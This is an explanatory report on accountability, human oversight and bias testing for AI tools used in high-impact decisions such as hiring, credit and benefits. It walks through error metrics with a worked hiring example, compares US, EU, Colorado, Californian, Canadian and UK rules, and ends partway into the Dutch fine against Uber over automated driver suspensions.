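# High-impact AI decisions: accountability, human oversight and testing for bias

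## How an AI-assisted decision is made, and the terms used to judge it

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, an insurance policy, a medical treatment or a welfare payment. The system takes in records about a person and returns a number, a rank or a label. The organisation then acts on this output, sometimes after a member of staff considers it. A high-impact decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person's rights, income, health, housing, education or access to services. The developer builds or sells the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. They are often separate organisations.

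The technology behind an AI-assisted decision can be simple. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, covers systems that apply fixed rules as well as those that learn from data.

Much of the vocabulary for judging these systems comes from other fields. The terms for errors come from statistics, and a strict meaning of "accountability" comes from the study of public administration. Some words, especially "bias", have several meanings, and people can argue for a long time without noticing that they are using them differently.

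### From application to appeal

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 applications a month and uses a screening tool to choose whom to interview. The process starts with data, both what each applicant submits and the past examples the developer used to build the tool. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hiring system of this sort. Applicants record video answers, one module transcribes the speech, and a second module, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, turns the answers into a fit score from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes errors in the transcript, especially when the speaker's first language is not English, and the score can then fall for reasons unrelated to the job.

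The next step is to score the person. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the ideal score as the probability that a person has the property of interest (here, being qualified) given everything on file. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though the score may seem only to inform somebody else's decision.

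A threshold then turns the score into a recommendation, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an applicant is qualified, C₁ the loss from wasting an interview on someone unqualified, and C₂ the loss from rejecting someone qualified. Advancing the applicant has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C₁ and rejecting them has an expected loss of p × C₂, so advancing is better when p is greater than C₁ / (C₁ + C₂). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half. If rejecting a qualified applicant is four times as bad as wasting an interview, the threshold drops to one fifth.

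Somebody has to choose those costs because the data can't determine them, and the employer's accounts never show the loss to an applicant who misses out on a job. An employer that fills its interview slots from the top of the ranking makes the same trade-off without stating it.

After the threshold is applied, a person may take part in the decision. In the case that Gaube and colleagues describe, a hiring manager uses the score to decide whom to invite and is free to ignore it. That freedom offers limited protection because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is usually called automation bias. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants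 the deployer to treat the system as if it ran on its own. That seems the safer assumption for any deployer that has not measured how often its staff disagree with the system.

Once the decision takes effect, it is an adverse outcome if it denies, ends, reduces or worsens something the person sought or had. Notice informs the person of the decision, and an appeal lets them contest it. The EDPS asks deployers to explain decisions well enough that people can understand, review and challenge them. Appeals can catch wrongful rejections, but even a good appeal process misses errors in a person's favour, such as an interview offered to an unqualified applicant, because that person has no reason to appeal.

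### Counting the errors

The employer's applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which could be men and women or people above and below a certain age; the arithmetic is the same. An applicant counts as "qualified" if a panel that read their full file judged them qualified. The panel can be wrong, so its verdict is a proxy for whether the applicant is qualified, and a real employer would seldom have such a verdict on everyone it rejected.

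| In one month | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Qualified | 2,400 | 1,268 | 3,668 |
| Advanced by the tool | 2,400 | 1,120 | 3,520 |
| Advanced and qualified | 2,280 | 1,064 | 3,344 |
| Advanced but not qualified | 120 | 56 | 176 |
| Qualified but not advanced | 120 | 204 | 324 |
| Wrong recommendations | 240 | 260 | 500 |

Group A is enough to define the basic terms:

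- The **selection rate** is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome: 2,400 of 6,000, or 40%.
- The **base rate** is the share of the group that truly has the property the tool tries to predict. Here that is also 2,400 of 6,000, or 40%.
- **Precision** is the share of the people selected who truly have the property: 2,280 of 2,400, or 95%.
- A **false positive** is a case wrongly given the predicted label, in this example an unqualified applicant whom the tool advanced. Group A has 120.
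- A **false negative** is a case wrongly denied the label, here a qualified applicant whom the tool did not advance. Group A has 120 of these too.

The selection rate matches the base rate by coincidence, and the match does not show that the tool is accurate. The tool advanced exactly as many people in group A as were qualified, but it still judged 240 people in that group incorrectly.

Error *rates* need more care than error counts because they depend on the divisor. *Classification* uses the standard definition of the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people whom the tool wrongly advanced. Here that is 120 of 3,600, or 3.3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry instead divides by the number of people the tool advanced, which gives 120 of 2,400, or 5%. That figure is 100% minus precision, so even specialists can confuse the two. The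 false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool failed to advance, which for group A is 120 of 2,400, or 5%. Anyone who receives a developer's test report should ask what each figure was divided by.

Sellers often quote accuracy, the share of all recommendations that are right. The tool's accuracy is 95%, since 9,500 of its 10,000 recommendations agree with the panel. But a useless tool that rejected every applicant would still be right 6,332 times, an accuracy of 63%. Accuracy also combines mistakes the employer will see with mistakes it may not. Its interviewers will meet the 176 people who should not have reached them, but not the 324 who should have. The employer will learn that those people exist only if someone reads a sample of the rejected files.

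### What "bias" can mean

People who call a system biased may mean unequal outcomes, where one group receives the favourable outcome less often than another, as measured by selection rates. They may instead mean unequal errors, where the tool is wrong more often about one group, or wrong in a way that harms that group more. Or they may mean that two individuals who are alike in every relevant respect got different results.

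One of these complaints can be true of a tool when the others are not. If the base rates of two groups differ, a tool that never made a mistake would still select them at different rates. A tool could also advance 40% of each group but select accurately in one and almost at random in the other, giving equal outcomes and very unequal errors. Even when outcomes or errors are equal across groups, a tool can treat like cases differently. *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning* (2020) makes the general point that a model can do well on group measures and still treat some individuals unfairly. The table above is enough to calculate outcomes and errors for groups A and B, but not to check whether similar applicants got similar results, because it doesn't show which applicants resemble each other.

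The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the maxim of treating like cases alike supports rival tests. It could require that equally qualified people get the same score, or that people with the same score be equally likely to be qualified. Deleting the field that records a person's group does not necessarily stop a model from using that information. *Classification* shows that many features, each only slightly related to group membership, can together reveal it with high accuracy.

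It also helps to say where in the process the bias arises. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) distinguishes unfairness in the input data, in the system, in a person's reading of the output and in the person's final decision. For example, a hiring manager may notice that a garbled transcript led to an applicant's low score and invite the applicant anyway. The outcome is then fair, but the unfair score is still a problem because another manager may not check the transcript.

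### Where a person can stand

Human oversight, broadly defined, is any arrangement that lets people watch, question, correct or stop an AI system. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a short guide for organisations, gives the common labels for the roles people play. A person "in the loop" approves each decision before anyone acts on it. A person "on the loop" monitors the system as it runs. A person "in command" shapes how the organisation uses and evaluates the system over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls much the same role "over the loop".

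The labels for human oversight overlap. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which is hard to tell apart from being "in the loop". Baum and Laux offer a better test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if no decision is made, and at most a switch if the decision goes ahead anyway, since they can change the outcome but are not needed for it. A well-known scale of automation lists requiring approval next to allowing a short time for a veto, yet the first makes the person a gate and the second makes them a switch. A deployer can check in the software which role the person has, without relying on job descriptions.

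**Deciding each case.** A person who decides case by case can catch details specific to one applicant. The hiring manager in the example from Gaube and colleagues has a tool that warns of bad audio and transcription errors, and can set the score aside and assess the applicant afresh. But someone who reads one file at a time cannot see patterns across applicants, such as one group advancing less often than another. At five minutes a file, reviewing 10,000 applications a month takes over 830 hours, roughly the working time of five people. Under that pressure, approval easily becomes a formality, and Baum and Laux rightly say that a person who clicks "approve" without exercising judgement is not overseeing anything.

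**Monitoring many cases.** In the same hiring example, a technician watches a dashboard for shifts in the scores of different subgroups and can stop the scoring module. The technician can spot drift and group patterns that wouldn't be visible in any single file, but only after the system has scored enough cases. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) tested software that runs alongside a decision system and raises an alert once it has enough evidence of unfairness. Early alerts substantially reduced the number of decisions that an unfair system made, but some people had already received decisions before the alert.

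Whether a monitor can help those people depends on when the outcome takes effect. Baum and Laux observe that reviewing logs each day or auditing each week changes future decisions but not the present one. If the employer held back every result until someone had checked the whole batch, the same review could still change those results. The length of the delay matters less than whether the check happens before the rejection letter is sent.

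Someone has to **set the rules** by choosing the threshold, defining "qualified", deciding which applicants the tool must not score and settling whether to use it at all. This person can correct mistakes in the rules that everyone else has to follow. A reviewer who conscientiously applies a bad threshold will still make bad decisions. But the rule-setter does not step in to help individual applicants, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that this kind of oversight scales well but catches individual harm late.

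Each position has a blind spot that another covers, so a deployer of any size will probably want to fill more than one. But when Gaube and colleagues wrote down who did what in their hiring example, they found a risk that two officially appointed overseers could each assume the other was watching, so that neither took responsibility.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a professional body or a superior. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

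Scholars disagree about the last element. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require that consequences be possible, even if they never follow, because that possibility separates being held to account from just handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress. Under his definition, if the employer published the table above on its website every month, it would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if some particular body could demand an explanation and do something about a bad one. Consulting applicants before buying the tool would not make the employer accountable either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

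*Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "responsibility" for a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and "liability" for the adverse legal implications of what someone did or failed to do. It describes accountability more loosely than Bovens does, as an expectation that guides conduct and lets people explain their reasons, with no forum that has power over them. Bovens's stricter version is easier to check because each element is either present or missing.

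Suppose the transcription module fails for three months and qualified applicants lose interviews. The developer's engineers may be responsible in the causal sense, and a court may find the employer liable. The decision owner is the named person in the deployer's organisation who answers for the system's decisions and can stop it. That person has to explain to the board why nobody noticed the failure. Naming someone is easy, but the person named may be unsuitable. The test in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is whether the system's behaviour traces back to a human who understood it and could influence it. A manager who can do neither fails that test, even if formally named as the decision owner.

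## Deciding whether a use of AI is high-impact

Software that ranks documents does little harm when it sorts old invoices, but the same software can deprive people of a livelihood when it sorts job applications. Organisations therefore need to classify each use of the software, and two questions settle most cases: how seriously does the decision affect the person, and how much does the AI output count towards it? It is safer to ask them in that order, because an organisation that starts with the second can reassure itself that a member of staff has the last word and never consider how serious the effect is.

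### The effect on the person

The simplest way to judge how serious a decision is would be to consider it without the AI. The deployer writes down what the decision gives or takes away, and whether the person could easily get the same thing elsewhere. At the example employer, 6,480 people lose the chance of an interview every month. Some of them may never receive a reply, but the system has still affected the outcome by passing them over.

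Lawmakers and officials have listed the decisions they regard as serious. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum better known as M-25-21, lists fifteen kinds of use that US federal agencies must presume to be high-impact. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced an earlier state AI law that never took effect, covers "consequential decisions" in seven domains.

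| Kind of decision | US memo M-25-21 | EU AI Act, Annex III | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, pay and dismissal | Federal jobs | Yes, including access to self-employment | Employees and applicants for employee jobs |
| Credit | Federal loans | Creditworthiness and credit scores | Yes, including loan servicing and debt collection |
| Insurance | Health insurance | Life and health insurance | All kinds, including claims |
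| Housing | Public housing | No separate entry | Renting or buying a home |
| Education | Only in the general definition | Admission, grading, exam monitoring | Enrolment and opportunities |
| Healthcare | Diagnosis, treatment, care under public insurance | Eligibility for public care, emergency triage | Yes, with a broad exemption |
| Public benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not decisions by state or local government |
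| Fraud detection | Fraud against government services | Financial fraud left out of the credit entry | Excluded |
| Policing and migration | Yes | Yes | No |

These rules leave large gaps. The federal memo does not bind private companies, and its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, even when the result is harsh. Annex III does not list car insurance or tenant screening by private landlords. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that Colorado's Act does not cover state and local governments, which make many of the decisions about public benefits. The Act also generally exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, including most hospitals and health insurers.

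Labelling a system as fraud detection can change whether the law treats it as high-impact. Suppose a model flags an insurance claim as suspicious and the payment stops. If the money comes from a federal benefits programme, the agency must presume that the use is high-impact. If it comes from a private insurer in Colorado, the fraud exclusion may take the decision out of the Colorado Act, although the claimant goes without the money in both cases. Some secrecy is defensible because a full explanation of a fraud check helps people evade it. But the Act already has a separate clause that excuses deployers from disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud controls. Excluding fraud prevention altogether is broader than necessary to prevent evasion, because it also removes the claimant's right to ask for a correction. The same problem could arise if the example employer added a filter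 to discard suspected fake applications, since a real applicant whom it discarded would lose an interview like any other rejected applicant.

Article 6(3) of the AI Act contains exceptions of a different kind. A system in a listed area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. These exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people. A tool that scores applicants on their likely fitness for a job profiles them, so the employer could not use these exceptions for its screening tool.

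A deployer can use these lists to find serious effects it might have overlooked, but should not use them to rule effects out. Vought likewise tells agencies that the fifteen purposes are not exhaustive and that the general definition determines whether a use is high-impact.

The rules also take effect on different dates. Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the memo's minimum practices for high-impact uses. A July 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. Colorado's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state adopted its implementing rules on 19 November 2026, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Enforcement may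 come later or not at all, because the AI company xAI is challenging the Act in federal court. The attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on the company's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

### The weight of the output

Under M-25-21, whether a use of AI is high-impact depends on whether the AI output is "a principal basis" for the decision. The memo does not define "principal", but the word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis. A high-impact use remains high-impact even if a human oversees it. However, the memo allows for AI to be used in a listed process without being a principal basis for its result. A tool that schedules interviews would be an example.

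In Colorado, the test is whether the output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The dispute has been over what counts as trivial. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two standards in August. One would have counted any factor with more than a trifling impact, even if other factors mattered more. The other would have let a deployer disregard the output if independent evidence played a significantly larger role. If a manager gave the score a fifth of the weight and an interview the rest, the first standard would cover the decision and the second might not.

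Business groups wanted a narrower test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that the proposed definitions were broader than California's and risked covering ordinary business activity. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the October hearing disagreed most about cases where the tool and an independent human reach the same result. Such cases are hard for any test of influence because agreement alone doesn't show whether the person followed the tool or reached the same view independently.

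The adopted rules deal with this problem by shifting the burden of proof to the deployer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an article by a recruitment commentator, quotes the text. The rules presume material influence if a tool ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer looks at the result before or during the decision. The deployer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence of a decision that went against the output also helps. Most of that list resembles the narrower August proposal, but the presumption makes the deployer prove its case. This seems a sensible compromise, since an applicant cannot know how long a recruiter spent on the file.

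The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets a much higher threshold. Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Taken literally, "solely" would exclude any decision that involved a single click by a member of staff. European regulators reject that reading in their guidance, which counts human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, are similar. They cover a tool only if the business decides without human involvement, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision.

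The EU's Court of Justice widened the GDPR test in December 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could not have explained the score because it had not calculated it, and SCHUFA, which could have explained it, would not have owed the applicant the explanation that Article 22 decisions require.

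Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how its recipient uses it, so the same score could be a decision for one lender and only a piece of information for another. A developer that provides scoring as a service therefore needs to know how its customers use the scores.

### The example employer under four tests

How the tests classify the employer's tool depends on what happens to the 6,480 applicants it recommends against each month. The table applies each test to the employer, although M-25-21 would bind the employer only if it were a federal agency.

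| What happens to the 6,480 | Principal basis (M-25-21) | Materially influences (Colorado) | Solely automated (GDPR wording) | Score as decision (*SCHUFA*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections go out and nobody opens the files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter approves each recommendation within seconds | Yes | Yes, with nothing to rebut it | Disputed | Yes |
| A recruiter reads each file with the score in view | Arguable | Presumed, but rebuttable with records | No | Only if results closely follow the score |
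| A recruiter records a view of each file before seeing the score | Probably not | Presumed, with stronger evidence against | No | Probably not |

All four tests give the same result when a decision is fully automated. They differ when a recruiter approves recommendations within seconds, as an overloaded team might well do. A lawyer could argue from the wording of the GDPR that a person took part in the decision. That argument would be harder to make under the other three tests, and European regulators would probably reject it too.

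The tests split differently when a recruiter reads each file with the score in view. The GDPR wording doesn't cover the employer, but Colorado's rules do unless the employer has kept evidence of the review. Staney describes a similar example in the Colorado rules, in which a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. Because the manager saw the score, the rules presume it influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this by documenting the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut the presumption.

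The *SCHUFA* column needs some caution because the case concerned a credit score that one organisation produced and another used. Article 22 does not limit the reasoning to lending, so a developer that sends fitness scores to employers has good reason to expect the same treatment. If the employer built and ran the tool itself, the ruling would add less, because there would be no second organisation and the outcome would depend mostly on whether the decision was solely automated.

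Reading time is a quick way to check any claim that staff decide independently. At five minutes each, the 6,480 files alone would take 540 hours a month to read, and the employer presumably bought the tool to avoid that work. If the employer says its use of the tool falls outside these tests because staff read everything, it should be able to show that they spent that time reading.

These tests also classify different things. M-25-21 classifies a use, and the AI Act mainly classifies a system by the purpose its developer intended. The GDPR's test applies to individual decisions, so the same tool can be involved in both automated and human ones. For example, if recruiters read only the files close to the threshold, an applicant with a middling score gets a human decision while one with a very low score gets an automated one.

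The employer would do best to base its internal label on the broadest test, Colorado's, and to treat doubtful cases as high-impact. It can then work out separately which duties each law imposes. Overclassifying a use adds some paperwork and testing, but the employer can see this extra work and reverse the decision. If it wrongly leaves a use out, that use may never be reviewed again.

### How organisations put themselves out of scope

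An organisation can do this without intending to evade the rules. A manager interviews every finalist and signs every offer, so to the organisation, people appear to make the hiring decisions. But nobody interviews the 6,480 applicants the tool turned down, and if nobody reads their files either, the tool decided their cases.

In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported on the recruitment practices of more than 30 employers. Many did not realise that they were making automated decisions. UK law treats a decision as solely automated when no person is meaningfully involved in it, so an employer can make such decisions while believing that its staff are in charge. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is across the country, but it does show that asking managers whether they make automated decisions is a poor way to find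 out.

Deployers can also avoid a high-impact classification by splitting a process into parts and assessing each one separately. The transcription module in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example looks like a narrow procedural task when taken alone, but its errors can prevent an applicant from getting an interview. The deployer should classify the whole process, from the applicant's data to the outcome, before deciding which parts need attention.

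The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that only summarise, organise or present information for a person, provided they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This exclusion is easy to apply to a tool that sorts files by date, but much harder to apply to a language model that condenses a ten-page application into three sentences, because the summary has to leave things out. If it omits a qualification, the applicant may lose the interview without receiving a score. A deployer that relies on this exclusion could give recruiters some files with the summary and similar files without it, then compare their decisions.

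The people who classify an organisation's uses of AI never hear about some of them. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) warns that recruiters and managers may use public tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot on their own initiative. A recruiter who pastes in twenty CVs and asks for the best five has created a ranking system without the organisation knowing. Outsourcing also hides uses. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example from the October draft of the Colorado rules in which a staffing firm's AI produces a shortlist and an employer hires from it. In that example, the employer remained responsible even though it had never bought or seen the software.

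Pilots deserve the same suspicion. Vought's memo exempts them from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. The exemption is reasonable for a short trial, but a system that has screened every applicant for a year is part of the regular hiring process, even if the agency calls it a pilot. Recording an end date for each pilot makes such cases easy to spot.

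### Inventories and written reasons

An AI inventory is a list of every use of AI in an organisation, including the uses it considers harmless. It should start from decisions, because a list of software purchases will miss a recruiter's use of a chatbot or a shortlist supplied by a staffing firm. For each decision that could seriously affect someone, the person compiling the inventory should ask the staff who do the work what they see on their screens, in what order, and, as Baum and Laux suggest, what happens if nobody acts.

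Each entry then needs a classification and a reason that somebody else can check. "Recruiters make the final decision" is a weak reason because it would also be true of recruiters who approve every recommendation. A better reason would state that recruiters read each file before they see the score, and would include the average time they spend and how often they depart from the recommendation. It would also include a name, a date and a list of changes that would prompt a review of the classification, such as a new threshold or a cut in staff.

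The departure rate is useful but easy to misread. Of the 6,480 applicants the tool turned down, 324, or 5%, were qualified. A recruiter who agreed with the panel on every file would therefore overturn 5% of the recommendations against applicants. If recruiters overturned only 1%, or about 65 a month, the employer would have reason to doubt that they were reading the files independently. A rate of 5% would not prove that they were, since they might be overturning the wrong cases. Without the panel's verdicts, the employer would not know what rate to expect, because a very accurate tool would also produce a low rate.

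M-25-21 applies much of this to the US government. Most federal agencies must update an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of it. If an official decides that a use on the presumed high-impact list is not high-impact, they must document the decision for the chief AI officer, who can overrule it. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision with its justification, as far as the law allows. An agency can also accept that a use is high-impact but waive a particular safeguard, and the chief AI officer must renew that waiver every year.

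An outsider can use these publications to check how an agency classifies its own uses of AI. They can mark every use in the agency's inventory that falls under one of the fifteen purposes, then look for a published reason wherever the agency has not labelled such a use high-impact. A total count of high-impact uses is much less informative, because a low count could mean that the agency uses AI cautiously or that it classifies its uses in its own favour.

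The memo presumes a use to be high-impact when AI "serves as a principal basis" for an action in one of fifteen listed categories. An official could therefore decide that a tool is not a principal basis, conclude that the presumption never applied, and write nothing down. The instruction to document exceptions suggests that such decisions should be recorded, and an agency that wants its classifications to be credible should record a reason for every use in a listed category. A private deployer can avoid the ambiguity by requiring a written reason whenever the effect on the person is serious, before anyone considers how much the decision relies on the AI's output.

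## Deciding when a human must take part

An organisation that has classed a use of AI as high-impact still has to decide how much of the work people should do. Existing laws and policies range from outright bans on AI to rules that only require people to monitor the statistics. The table lists five levels of human involvement, from strictest to loosest, and shows how much reading the example employer would have to do at each level if each file takes five minutes.

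| Rule | What people read each month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | All 10,000 applications | 833 |
| A human makes every decision | All 10,000 applications, with the tool's output as one source | 833 |
| A human confirms every adverse outcome | The 6,480 applications the tool recommends against | 540 |
| A human reviews on request | 648 applications, if one rejected applicant in ten asks | 54 |
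| A human monitors in aggregate | Group statistics and, say, a sample of 500 applications | 42 |

### From a ban to a dashboard

A ban suits a use that would be wrong even if the software never made a mistake. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. If the example employer hired in the EU, it could not add software that read excitement or embarrassment from applicants' faces. Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that several US jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition, a use that critics consider unjust however accurate the technology becomes. The drawback of a ban is losing whatever the software would have done better than people, who have biases of their own.

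Short of a ban, the strictest rule lets software inform decisions but has a human make each one, favourable or not. Canada's federal government applies this rule to its more serious decisions. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels and requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, before it can run. The government amended the Directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the human decision and added that people must check the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Having a human make every decision can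 catch wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals, including a licence granted to someone unfit to hold it, but it leaves the deployer with little saving from the tool.

Canadian officials determine a system's impact level with a questionnaire whose scoring can understate severe effects on people. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and Level III starts at 51% of the maximum. Questions about effects on people are worth up to 52 points, the type of decision up to 8, and data up to 55. A system with the full 60 points for effects and decision type, and none for anything else, would score 36%, which is Level II, where software may decide alone. No real system would score zero on everything else, but simple, clean data can still offset part of a severe effect. Officials who don't know an answer must also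 choose the lowest-scoring option, so an unknown risk can lower the level. A private deployer would do better to score unknown risks high and to require human involvement whenever an effect is severe, whatever the total score.

A cheaper rule lets software approve on its own and requires a human only for adverse decisions. Several US states apply it to health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional in California may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A similar Arizona law took effect in July 2026 and requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. Patients with straightforward claims can still get instant approval. The insurer pays for the clinicians' time, and nobody has to check the approvals.

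California will apply a related rule to discipline and dismissal under SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to make these decisions, as the National Law Review explains. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee about the system and the human check. The employee can then ask for a description of the data the system used.

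SB 947 has three weak points. First, the law lets the person who corroborates use either the same data as the system or other relevant information, such as personnel files. Someone who checks only the same data will not notice errors in it. If a faulty time clock records an employee as late, the log will support the dismissal however carefully a manager reads it. Second, the law excludes gig workers, although app-based platforms make heavy use of automated management. Third, employees cannot sue under it for lost wages. They depend mostly on the state's Labor Commissioner and government prosecutors, though they can sue on the state's behalf for penalties of $500 per violation.

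Under the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until two competent people have separately verified it. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by matching a face on a camera feed to a database. If each person would miss one false match in ten, the pair would miss one in a hundred only if their mistakes were independent, and they probably won't be, since both will look at the same blurred picture beside the same suggested name. The requirement also does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do great damage in those areas. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

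Review on request costs far less because most people never ask. From January 2027, Colorado's Act will let people ask for human review of an adverse outcome, but only where review is "commercially reasonable". A company with thousands of rejections a month could argue that the volume makes review unreasonable, and such companies have the most reason to automate. People also have to know that they can ask, and the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

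The example employer shows how few wrongly rejected applicants such a right may help. Suppose one rejected applicant in ten asks for review, and qualified applicants ask no more often than others. About 32 of the 324 qualified people whom the tool turned down would then get a review. If qualified applicants were twice as likely to ask, the figure would be about 65. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, most of the 324 would still be rejected.

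In the loosest form of oversight, people monitor results in aggregate. Canada takes this approach at Levels I and II, where decisions can be issued without direct human involvement, but officials must test the system for bias before launch and monitor its outcomes on a schedule. Such monitoring costs little, but it comes too late for a person whose case has already been decided wrongly.

### Article 22 and the British alternative

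Article 22 of the GDPR combines two of these levels. By default, an organisation may not leave a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to software alone. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The article makes exceptions where automation is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

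Much therefore depends on what "necessary" means. European regulators interpret it narrowly in their 2018 guidelines, so automation does not qualify merely because it is cheaper. But they give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a popular job, which may need software to sift out irrelevant ones before anyone can draw up a shortlist. The example employer might rely on that, but one in twenty of the people its tool sifts out is qualified, so the tool is not removing only irrelevant applications. Even if the exception applied, every rejected applicant could still demand that a human look at the case.

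The UK inherited Article 22 and loosened it in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. UK organisations can now make most significant decisions by software alone without meeting one of the three exceptions. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. Organisations must still inform people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In effect, most decisions now require human involvement only when someone requests it, rather than by default.

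The British reform has some merit. The old rule encouraged organisations to add a token human to escape Article 22, and an openly automated decision with a working right of review may serve people better than one that a human approves without scrutiny. But an employer that wrongly believes its recruiters make the decisions, as many did in the Information Commissioner's Office's sample, will not tell applicants that they can ask for human review.

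The EU may move the same way. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automation is lawful. PPC Land reports that, under the proposal, an organisation would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could have made it. This was still a proposal in August 2026, when the Dutch regulator used the existing article to impose one of the largest fines in GDPR history.

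### The Uber case

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked its European drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. It suspended some drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud. The triggers included unnecessary detours that inflated the fare and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the Dutch regulator, sometimes to permanent removal. Suspended drivers could not earn money through Uber.

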